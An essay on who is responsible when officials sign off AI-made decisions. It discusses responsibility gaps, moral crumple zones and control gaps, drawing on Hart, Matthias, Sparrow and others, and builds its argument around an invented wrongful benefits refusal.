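# Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones for people who sign off on AI decisions

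## What it means to be responsible for a decision one signs

Governments, courts and hospitals use AI systems to make or recommend decisions about people, and the rules for those systems often require a person to approve the result. That formal approval is a sign-off, and the signatory is the named person who gives it and is supposed to answer for the decision. Lawyers and engineers call the broader arrangement a "human in the loop". It appeals to lawmakers partly because a person is easy to find, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in the law article *Humans in the Loop* that even policymakers who want a human in the loop rarely specify what that person should do.

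Part of the trouble is that "responsible" has several meanings that people conflate in ordinary speech. An invented case helps to separate them.

Suppose a benefits agency has an AI system that decides 10,000 claims a month. The system compares each application with tax and earnings records and marks it for payment or refusal. No decision takes effect until a named official signs it. The system counts one man's one-off back payment as a regular wage and marks his claim for refusal, though he qualifies. The official signs the refusal with the rest of the batch, and the man cannot pay his rent. Is she responsible for the refusal?

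### Five things the question could mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in full in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his role, for the loss of the ship because he caused it, and for his actions because he was sane. He was also legally and morally responsible for the deaths. The official's sanity is not in doubt. The other senses matter here, with blame and legal liability treated separately and answerability added.

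Causing the harm is the weakest of these senses of responsibility. The official helped to cause the refusal, since it would not have gone out without her signature. So did the programmer who wrote the rule about income, and so did the system itself. Causes need not be people, and Hart's captain held the winter storms responsible. But causing something settles very little about fault. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a visitor who breaks his host's Ming vase because a running child knocks him into it. The visitor is not to blame, although his body broke the vase.

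For Hart, a person has role-responsibility when she holds an office to which an organisation attaches specific duties, for other people's welfare or for the organisation's purposes. The official has this responsibility from the day she takes the post, before any claim has gone wrong. She still has it while she is on leave and her deputy signs, although she causes none of the refusals made then. The programmer helped to cause the refusal, but he does not share her role-responsibility because he has no duty to review this man's claim.

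Answerability means that others may properly ask a person to explain and justify what happened. In Duff's example, you come home to find your car badly damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You should not blame me yet, but you can expect an explanation, and you can criticise me if I shrug and walk off. I might offer a justification (I swerved to avoid a child, and that was the right thing to do) or an excuse (my well-maintained steering suddenly failed). With either reply I avert blame but accept that the damage was mine to explain. Duff thinks that in ordinary morality people owe such explanations even for pure accidents. In public office, answerability extends further than in his examples, since the refused man may properly put his question to the official's successor, who had no part in the decision.

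The philosopher David Shoemaker uses "answerability" more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he separates answerability, which concerns a person's judgments about what was worth doing, from attributability, which concerns her character, and accountability, which concerns her regard for other people. On that reading, an official who signed the batch unread can explain why she signed without reading, but she cannot give her reasons for refusing this man because she never had any.

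Blameworthiness requires fault, meaning wrongful conduct without justification or excuse. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, connected blame with resentment, which he saw as a response to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he did it in contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. The refused man loses the same money whether the official studied his file and was deceived by a false record or never opened it, but he has much to resent only if she never opened it. She can also be at fault without harming anyone, for example if she carelessly signs a month's claims unread and the system happens to get every one right.

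Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay or exposure to a legal penalty. (Duff also uses the word for moral blame.) Either liability or blame can exist without the other. One of Duff's examples is a pollution offence of which a person is guilty even if she could not reasonably have known that she was polluting the water. Conversely, someone who breaks a vase through mere negligence deserves blame but does not commit the English offence of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. In the benefits case, the agency might owe the man his arrears although nobody there did anything wrong, while a careless official might owe him nothing.

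### Control and knowledge

Most of the argument about AI and responsibility concerns blameworthiness, for which philosophers usually set two conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), a person is responsible if and only if they meet both. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise and so affected the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and risking. Both conditions are familiar from everyday pleas, such as "He couldn't help it" and "He didn't know", which Strawson lists.

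The official formally has control if her screen has a button for rejecting the system's decision. But a full-time month has about 160 working hours, or 9,600 minutes, so 10,000 claims leave her less than a minute for each, even if she does nothing else. She also lacks control if a manager reinstates every refusal she blocks, because pressing the button then makes no difference to the man and his rent.

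A well-known objection to defining control as the ability to do otherwise comes from a case the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1969. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can force him to by interfering with his thinking, but never has to, because Jones does it for his own reasons. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Likewise, an official who dislikes claimants and gladly signs a refusal she knows to be wrong cannot clear herself by pointing out that her manager would have pushed it through anyway.

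John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. They require guidance control instead, which roughly means that the person's own way of deciding is responsive to reasons. If the official signs whatever appears on the screen, she would have signed whether or not the man qualified. She may well be responsible for signing in that way, but it is much harder to argue that she guided the decision about him.

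The knowledge condition has more parts. The encyclopedia's entry lists four things a blameworthy person plausibly has to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to her. Philosophers dispute all of these, especially the last. The official knows that she is approving a batch and that refusing an eligible person is wrong. It is harder to say whether she knows the consequences. If the system errs in one claim out of a hundred, she approves about 100 wrong decisions a month. She can know this, yet she may be unable to identify any of them.

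Some philosophers hold that a person knows what she risks only if she believes that a harm of exactly the kind that occurred might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might be harmed. An official who knows the error rate seems to meet both requirements, because she expects some of the refusals she signs to be wrongful. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) takes a similar view of executives, who can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. But Thompson's executives can change how the work is done. If the official can only sign or decline, her general knowledge gives her a good reason to protest about the process, but it is a rather weak ground for blaming her for a particular wrongful refusal.

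Ignorance is not always an excuse. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button in a gym, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, his ignorance would be his own fault, and most philosophers deny that it would fully excuse him. The same applies to an official who skipped the training or left the audit of the system's errors unopened, but not to one whose agency never gave her the audit.

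To meet both conditions in the refused man's case, the official would need some sign that his file was wrong (such as the payslips themselves, not just the system's summary of them), time to look at it, a fair idea of where the system tends to fail, and authority to stop the refusal permanently. Authority to stop refusals is of little use to an official who cannot tell which ones are wrong. This is one reason to sympathise with the philosophers who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, treat knowledge as part of control and not as a separate condition.

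### Many hands

People other than the official may also be responsible. Somebody wrote the eligibility rules, somebody else trained the system, a third person bought it, and a manager decided that one signatory could cover 10,000 claims. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to attribute moral responsibility to any of them. He rejected the two usual solutions, holding the person at the top responsible or holding the whole organisation responsible. He preferred to ask whether each individual helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He also rejected the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it works for one person, it works for everyone who could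 have taken her place, and then nobody is responsible. In later work, however, Thompson concedes that the faults that can be attributed to individuals often add up to less than the harm.

### What a sign-off can be for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons for putting a human in the loop, among them protecting people's dignity, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. Four purposes matter most for a signature on an official decision, and an arrangement that serves one can easily fail to serve another.

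The obvious purpose of a sign-off is to catch errors. The three lawyers give MIDAS as a cautionary example. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used this system to accuse people of fraud and begin taking their tax refunds and wages, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the reviewers contributed, and a process in which 44 percent of accusations are wrong is still a poor example of human oversight. But if the aim is to catch errors, a sign-off should be judged by how many it removes, and the signature itself doesn't matter.

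A signature can also give the citizen someone to ask. The refused man needs reasons, if only to decide whether to accept or contest the refusal, and the official who signed may be able to give them when the system cannot. That works only if she understands why the system refused him. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that otherwise her explanation is little more than a rationalisation. It may also make the decision look more legitimate than it is.

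Signing can also carry legal liability. A statute could make the signatory, or the agency on whose behalf she signs, liable for every wrongful refusal, so the man would not have to trace the error through the programmers and managers. Duff describes a milder rule that British legislators have used for unsafe food. The prosecution has to prove only that a shopkeeper sold it, and the shopkeeper can avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Under a similar rule for sign-off, the official would have to show that she had checked properly. With less than a minute per claim, she would struggle to do so however conscientious she was. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which analyses such arrangements using computer science, argues more generally that they are prone to failures "often out of the humans' control" and urges lawmakers to avoid making scapegoats.

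The last purpose is deterrence, since people who expect to be punished for carelessness tend to take more care. Some philosophers have built their whole account of responsibility on this. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible is simply asking whom to punish or reward in order to influence behavior. The standard objection is that this view can, in unusual cases, justify blaming people known to be innocent. A more practical difficulty for sign-off is that a penalty can only improve conduct that the person is able to change. If the official faces dismissal for each wrongful refusal, she will read faster, refuse to sign anything, or find another job. Threatening whoever set her workload might do more to prevent wrongful refusals.

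Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that nobody in these debates thinks it reasonable to hold someone morally responsible when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution. A public authority's refusal to pay a man money he is entitled to is different, and he will feel strongly that somebody should answer for it. One worry is that nobody is properly responsible, because nobody controlled or foresaw the error. The philosopher Andreas Matthias attributed this responsibility gap to learning machines in 2004. The opposite worry is that the official who signed will take the blame for an error she could not have prevented, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

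## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does

The worry that nobody is responsible rests on a short argument. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias makes it about machines that go on learning while people use them. In outline it goes like this:

1. A person is justly responsible for something only if she controls it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
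2. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules as it goes, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does on a given occasion.
4. So neither of them is justly responsible for what it does on that occasion.

Common knowledge of how a product behaves can serve as its manual. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

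The claim about learning machines is based on how programming has changed. A programmer who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction, and any error is the programmer's own. Training a neural network instead produces a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly. If the network also learns by trial and error while in use, its designer has to permit some errors, because it learns by making them.

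### A vehicle, an elevator and a biopsy

Matthias first describes a vehicle on Mars that a NASA technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible, which doesn't trouble him because society bears the loss from such accidents. In his second case, the vehicle steers itself. It stores a video image of each stretch of terrain with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose a route when it meets similar-looking ground. It also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that his algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing.

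It isn't obvious that the second loss is more troubling than the first, since nobody was at fault or hurt either time. The elevator example is better because a person suffers a loss. A group of elevators learns the traffic patterns in an office tower, and one day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias allows that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate question from who is responsible for the executive's wait.

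Matthias's cancer example comes closest to official decisions about people. Researchers built a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. They made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in exchange. A false alarm can cost a healthy person money and cause great distress. Matthias holds that the programmer did the best he could, and so is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knew the system's limitations beforehand. But the programmer had control in this case, because he knew there would be false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers. He has a good justification for that choice, but he still made it, and a healthy patient diagnosed with cancer could reasonably ask him to justify it.

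### Why not have an expert check?

In a footnote to the cancer case, Matthias considers what he calls the trivial solution, in which a human expert verifies each diagnosis and assumes responsibility for it. He dismisses this form of sign-off in a few lines. He argues that clinics would use the machine precisely where they have no expert, and that if every machine could have one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

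The footnote concerns remote clinics, but he argues more broadly that supervision is increasingly impossible, either in principle or for economic reasons. It is impossible in principle when the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or when it handles too many variables too quickly, as the control system of a nuclear power plant does. The benefits official's problem is mostly economic. If a proper check of one claim takes half an hour, checking 10,000 claims a month takes 5,000 hours, which is the work of about 31 full-time officials instead of one. The agency could hire them, but the system might then save it little or no money.

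The footnote is too strong as a general claim. Checking a decision can take much less time than making it. An official might need an hour to assemble a man's earnings history, but only two minutes to notice a one-off payment once the system has laid the payments side by side. A pathologist and a machine might also catch different mistakes, in which case a clinic with one would still want the other.

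Still, anyone who defends sign-off has to meet two demands at once. The check must be cheap enough to leave the machine worth having and good enough to give the signatory real control over the result. Where verifying a decision takes as long as making it, and the agency can't afford to do the work twice, no arrangement meets both. The signature is then no evidence that anybody controlled the decision. (Whether the signatory could become responsible simply by declaring that she takes responsibility is another matter.)

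### Sparrow's process of elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers each candidate for blame in turn, including the machine itself, which Matthias does not consider. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an autonomous aircraft does it.

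Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. A system that learns from its surroundings may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, but Sparrow thinks that a truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the officer would be taking the blame for decisions he did not control. Sparrow agrees that officers may be responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible if they do. The remaining candidate is the machine, which people could hold responsible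 only if they could punish it. Punishment only makes sense if the machine can suffer in a way that people could pity or regret, and Sparrow believes that machines never will.

He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines and should find a way to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

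The step from artillery to autonomous weapons is the weakest in the argument. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". If a commander knows that one strike in fifty will go wrong, it is hard to see why he should be responsible when the cause is wind but not when it is software.

The obvious remedy is to have a human operator approve every strike. Sparrow expects this to work until combat becomes too fast for a human to approve each one. He adds that a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may see other aircraft only as icons that software has already marked as friend or foe, which raises the question of whether the pilot is responsible for shooting if the software is wrong. The benefits official is in a similar position. She makes the final decision on each refusal,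 but what she knows about the claim comes from the system's summary.

### What counts as a gap

Da Silva quotes two later attempts to define a responsibility gap precisely. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich holds that a gap exists if and only if (1) a merely minimal agent does something, (2) no one is responsible for it, and (3) if a human being had done it, that person would be responsible. A merely minimal agent can decide and act but cannot be morally responsible. Himmelreich requires such an agent so that the definition excludes floods and landslides.

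The system that counted the man's one-off back payment as a regular wage is plausibly a minimal agent. But its refusal took effect only when the official signed it, so one could call the refusal her act, and then Himmelreich's definition doesn't apply. That seems too easy a way to rule out responsibility gaps. If her signature was only a formality, we can ask whether a human clerk in the system's place would have been responsible. He would be if the record clearly labelled the money as a back payment and he misread it. If the record itself described the money as a monthly wage, he would have an excuse, and the system's refusal would leave no gap either, because a careful person would have made the same mistake.

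Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer hold that a responsibility gap requires a mismatch. It must seem fitting to hold one or more people to account for something to a certain degree, while either no one is a fitting candidate or the candidates are accountable to a degree that doesn't match. This suits the benefits agency better, because several people there may be a little at fault. Suppose the official signed without reading, her manager set a workload that made reading impossible, and a tester forgot about back payments. Each deserves some criticism. If leaving a man unable to pay his rent seems to call for more than any of them deserves, there is a mismatch, even though some people are responsible.

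The word "seems" is a problem in this definition because people often want more blame than anyone deserves, particularly after a serious harm. Da Silva therefore counts only intuitions that are robust and, plausibly, justified. That helps, but much of the dispute about gaps is over which intuitions are justified.

### Foreseeing an error or only its kind

Nobody could have predicted that the elevators would strand that executive on that day. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press collection, argues that someone can be responsible for a harm without having been able to predict it in that way. Its example is a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment or have known when the seizure would come, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose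 to drive. Likewise, the owner of a self-driving car doesn't know when or where it will hit someone, but he knows, or should know, that it might.

Matthias answers this kind of point briefly. He writes that even if one knows that 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, this does not guarantee against error, and so it is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility. This dismisses the point too quickly, because the driver also has only a probability to go on. A defender of Matthias could more plausibly reply that the driver was wrong to drive, whereas an agency that installs a system that makes fewer mistakes than its clerks did has taken a reasonable risk. The agency foresaw that some eligible people would still lose their benefits, but it is not obviously at fault.

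Much also depends on how broadly one describes the kind of outcome that people must foresee. Everybody can foresee that any system will refuse some eligible people, so if the knowledge condition requires only that, ignorance will hardly ever be an excuse. But a careful agency might well fail to foresee that its system would treat back payments as wages. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a responsibility gap where the consequences were unforeseeable. The disagreement is then about how much detail the people who deploy a system ought to foresee, and philosophy probably cannot supply one answer for elevators, weapons and benefits.

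AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and can operate other software, complicate this argument. An article on AIhub describes an "accountability vacuum" around them, partly because they act faster than people can intervene and partly because no single person controls every link in the chain of causes. An agent with a broad task can also go wrong in more ways than a system that only approves or refuses claims. But the article also warns that talk of a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from people's decisions about its training, permissions and deployment. For example, an agency can refuse to let an agent alter payment records without knowing what the agent would have written there. The premise that nobody can control a learning machine therefore needs qualifying, because people can make some harmful actions impossible for an agent even when they cannot predict what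 it will do.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he could have left the car at home. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". When someone lacked control or knowledge at the time of the harm, philosophers look for an earlier fault that explains why. Ignorance that results from such a fault is culpable, as it was for the man in the gym who threw away the treadmill's booklet unread.

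Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that the earlier fault may be somebody else's. If you sabotage another person's car, you may well be responsible for her crash. In their example, an industrial plant's safety officers and managers fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The people running the plant day to day have an excuse, so the blame passes to the officers and managers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such people "enablers", a group that also includes a machine's designers, manufacturers and regulators.

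Tracing covers much of what goes wrong in offices. If the agency never tested its system on back payments, it is to blame for not knowing about the fault. Tracing also covers people who use machines to avoid blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, argue that it is a distinct wrong to use a technology to obscure one's own responsibility and fend off demands for an account. A minister who buys a system so that nobody can blame him for refusals is blameworthy for buying it for that reason. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give much the same reply to the fear that companies will use responsibility gaps as a loophole.

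But tracing only works if there was an earlier fault. Suppose the agency tested the system thoroughly, published the error rates and had no safer system to choose, which Matthias thinks may be true of the elevators. Then the refusal can't be traced to a fault. Even if there was a fault, it may have been a small one with terrible results, and Köhler, Roughley and Sauer would still see a mismatch.

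Tracing responsibility also tends to lead away from the official who signed. She didn't choose the system, commission the tests or set her own workload. Unless she left the audit unopened, the people to question are mostly her superiors and the system's makers.

### Machines that have stopped learning

Matthias builds his argument mainly on machines that keep learning while in use. His elevators have to do this so that idle ones wait on the 34th floor during a week-long conference there and stop waiting there when it ends. Nobody can fully check what such a system has learned, because it keeps changing.

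Developers can instead freeze a system after training it, so that an agency uses the same version it tested. The maker still can't list everything the system will do, but it can provide part of an operating manual by reporting how the system performed on, say, 50,000 old claims, with separate results for each type of income. An official who is worried about back payments can test the system on a made-up claim that includes one. For a system like the one in the benefits agency, this weakens the argument considerably.

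Freezing a system after training doesn't refute the argument, because one of Matthias's complaints about neural networks still applies. People can test a network and observe the results, but they can't look up what it has learned or, more worryingly, what it has failed to learn. Tests reveal only the errors that the test cases happen to trigger, and the benefit rules may change a month later. AI agents also blur the difference between learning and frozen systems. The underlying model may be frozen while the agent keeps notes on earlier cases and reads new documents, so its behaviour in June can depend on what it read in May.

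### Is it only many hands?

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to older problems, and which one depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, the right model is a responsible collective, such as a company that people blame as a whole. If it is a moral agent that can't bear responsibility, or not a moral agent at all, the gap is just the problem of many hands. The 2025 journal version, *Uncovering the gap*, defends the same conclusion. On this view, AI makes a more modest difference. It adds new things to be responsible for, namely huge databases and the criteria used in training, and AI systems are far more numerous than earlier technologies. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow in a similar spirit, claiming that the military chain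 of command offers a way to settle who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues against reducing responsibility gaps to the problem of many hands. In a case of many hands, the difficulty is working out who is responsible for how much, whereas in a gap no one is responsible. The chapter's example of many hands is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had defects for which its designers were responsible. Yet Da Silva reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit used the same ferry to illustrate a responsibility gap, since the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. Both descriptions could be correct, because several people were at fault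 but their combined fault may still have been less than so many deaths seem to call for.

A responsibility gap can arise even in a small group. Da Silva also discusses a three-member committee that will cut its colleagues' pay to fund safety measures only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Suppose each member says no to a different question and therefore opposes the cut. Every question still passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead, and each member can point to their own no vote.

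A defender of Matthias can point to an engineer who designs, trains and operates a learning machine alone. She takes every sensible precaution, but the machine injures a neighbour in a way that nobody could have expected. She has no one to share the responsibility with, so the difficulty can't be how to divide it. Llorca Albareda's reduction fits the benefits agency well, where programmers, buyers and managers all played a part, but it does not cover the engineer's case.

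### Too little control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist, holding that either a harm is blameless or somebody is indirectly to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also set out an argument that the idea of such a gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so blame can't be both fitting and impossible to attribute.

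The incoherence argument refutes only a definition of the gap on which blame really is fitting. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer require only that holding someone to account seems fitting, and things can seem fitting when they aren't. Matthias described the gap as cases where the usual ways of ascribing responsibility are "not compatible with our sense of justice". Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that this conflict exists.

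Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Himmelreich's comparison with a responsible human being. They argue that a minimal agent is more like a young child, and that it is no problem that young children are not blameworthy. It isn't clear that this comparison helps their case. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how terrifying it is when intelligent actors bear no moral responsibility, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses a child soldier to suggest that the officer who recruited him is responsible. If a benefits agency let young children decide claims, the children's innocence would not reassure people, who would want to know who had put them in charge.

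Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's positive proposal is more useful. They think the real problem is a control gap. An agent has a control gap if and only if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should emulate. They measure the shortfall by risk. A sober driver with the sun in her eyes may have an accident for which no one is to blame, because the risk was acceptable. A drunk driver imposes an unacceptable risk even if he hits nobody. A machine has a control gap if it is riskier than is morally acceptable for machines of its type, and its enablers have a duty to close the gap.

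Other papers revise the concept of a responsibility gap in different ways. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) replaces it with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) counts at least four gaps. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility.

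Asking about control gaps is useful partly because an agency can do it before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the benefits system gets one claim in a hundred wrong. If a competent agency could have reduced that to one in a thousand at reasonable cost, the system probably has a control gap, and whoever put it into use in that state is to blame. Adding the official's signature doesn't close the gap unless she can catch the errors.

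If no one could get the error rate below one in a hundred, and that risk is acceptable, then on this account the wrongful refusal of the man's claim was a blameless accident, much like the loss of the Mars vehicle. He may find that hard to accept, since the agency knew its system would wrongly refuse some people. But the agency still owes him his back payments and an explanation, and it can give him both without blaming anyone.

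## Which kinds of responsibility go missing, and whether it matters

An agency that blames no one for a mistake still keeps some kinds of responsibility if it can explain the mistake and pay a man the arrears it owes him. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci split the responsibility gap into four gaps with different causes: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They add that a bureaucracy using quite simple software can also produce such gaps, so they don't require machine learning.

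### Four gaps and one signature

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. For example, a car can crash after its driver relied on software from several companies, data from other drivers and rules from several agencies, without any individual having been able to predict or prevent the crash. A signature doesn't close this gap. The benefits official deserves blame for approving the refusal only if she had control and knowledge, and in that case she would deserve just as much blame if she had approved it with a nod.

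A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic AI system may be unable to tell her patient how it distinguishes the sick from the healthy, and its designers may not be much help. The official is in the same position if her screen shows only the word "refuse". Sign-off could close this gap if the screen also showed that the system had counted a back payment as a monthly wage, and if she had time to look.

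Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their definition of public accountability from Mark Bovens. An official has to explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a tribunal or a parliamentary committee, which can question and judge her, and she may face consequences. Digital systems have moved much of the discretion once held by caseworkers who met claimants in person to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. Some of them work for private contractors. The writer Virginia Eubanks has described contractors that could not or would not say why welfare systems in some US states had gone wrong.

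A signature helps a little here because it gives the committee someone to summon. But the official who signed didn't decide how the software should treat back payments, and she may never have met the person who did. If the committee questions only her, the signature has made the responsibility gap harder to see.

Active responsibility concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Some people who build or use AI don't realise that preventing harm is part of their job, like a manager who believes that the side effects of her firm's products are not her concern. Others know their duty but can't carry it out, like soldiers with a new weapon who know the laws of war but lack the training or firmness to resist pressure from their superiors. Sign-off probably helps most with the first problem, because an official whose name goes on every refusal can hardly think that wrongful refusals are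 none of her business. But it won't give her the courage to hold up a batch while her manager waits, and it may encourage the programmers to think that catching errors is now her job, not theirs.

Da Silva objects that these are different problems under one name. He would reserve the term "responsibility gap" for the kind of mismatch that Köhler, Roughley and Sauer describe, which can remain when the other problems are solved. Even if the agency published a clear account of how its system misread the payment, there might still be nobody to blame.

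He is right that no single remedy closes all four gaps. Requiring a signature, for example, helps somewhat with active responsibility but not with culpability. This is also a reason to keep the list of four, whatever we call them, because an agency that announces "a responsible official signs every decision" has not said which of the four problems it has solved.

### Answers when there is nobody to blame

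In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target either, the demand to hold somebody responsible is ill-founded, so nothing is missing.

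According to Da Silva, Tigard also thinks that other practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some cases in which there is no one to blame. This is plausible for the refused man. He may mostly want to know why the agency refused him and whether it will happen again next month, and an official who has done nothing wrong can tell him both.

Still, as Da Silva points out, getting answers doesn't show that there is someone to blame. Suppose the man has lost his flat, and the agency truthfully tells him that it tested the system thoroughly but missed this problem. He may well feel that this answer isn't enough. Tigard has to say that this feeling, though natural, is a mistake.

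Whether it is a mistake depends partly on an older dispute. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, distinguish two views. On the first, facts about a person's control and knowledge determine whether she is responsible, and our resentment is at best a fairly good guide to those facts. On the second, which they trace to Strawson, our practices of holding one another responsible make us responsible. Gaps are easy to understand on the first view, because people can resent a harm for which no one is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held the second view and also believed in gaps.

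Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people started blaming them, which is an obvious problem for views that explain blameworthiness by our practices of blaming. Defenders of these views reply that the reaction must also be fitting. But then we need to know what would make it fitting to resent the official, and it is hard to explain this without mentioning what she knew and what she could do.

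### What exactly is bad about a gap?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is willing to accept that gaps exist and asks why they matter. He first argues that a gap can arise only where people took proper care, since an engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is clearly to blame if it injures bystanders.

The most common worry about responsibility gaps is that they weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can legitimately avoid blame will try less hard to prevent it. Königs replies that anyone who stops taking care can, for that reason, justly be blamed, punished or made to pay compensation.

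I find this convincing about what people deserve but less convincing about how they will behave, because that depends on what they expect to happen to them.

 

Königs concedes that with new technology it is often hard to say what due care requires, so some people will get more blame than they deserve and others less. If an agency expects that tribunals can't tell careful testing from careless testing, it has little reason to pay for careful testing. Königs classes this uncertainty as a difficulty in finding out who is responsible rather than a true gap, but the distinction may not matter to the man who was refused.

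Another worry is about respect. Sparrow thinks that killing enemies when nobody can be responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. Königs answers that saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect, and that governments can show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute of silence. Monuments don't show much respect, since a state could also build them for people it had killed carelessly. His point about priorities is stronger, since most claimants would presumably prefer a system that wrongly refuses fewer people to one that always provides someone to blame.

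Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that society already lives with accidents that are nobody's fault, such as when a bridge or building collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. They think we can accept the same from AI if it lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI.

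Unlike a bridge collapse, a refusal is also a statement, made in the name of the state, that someone is not entitled to something, and it stands until somebody withdraws it. So even when nobody is to blame, a refusal leaves officials with work that a collapse does not.

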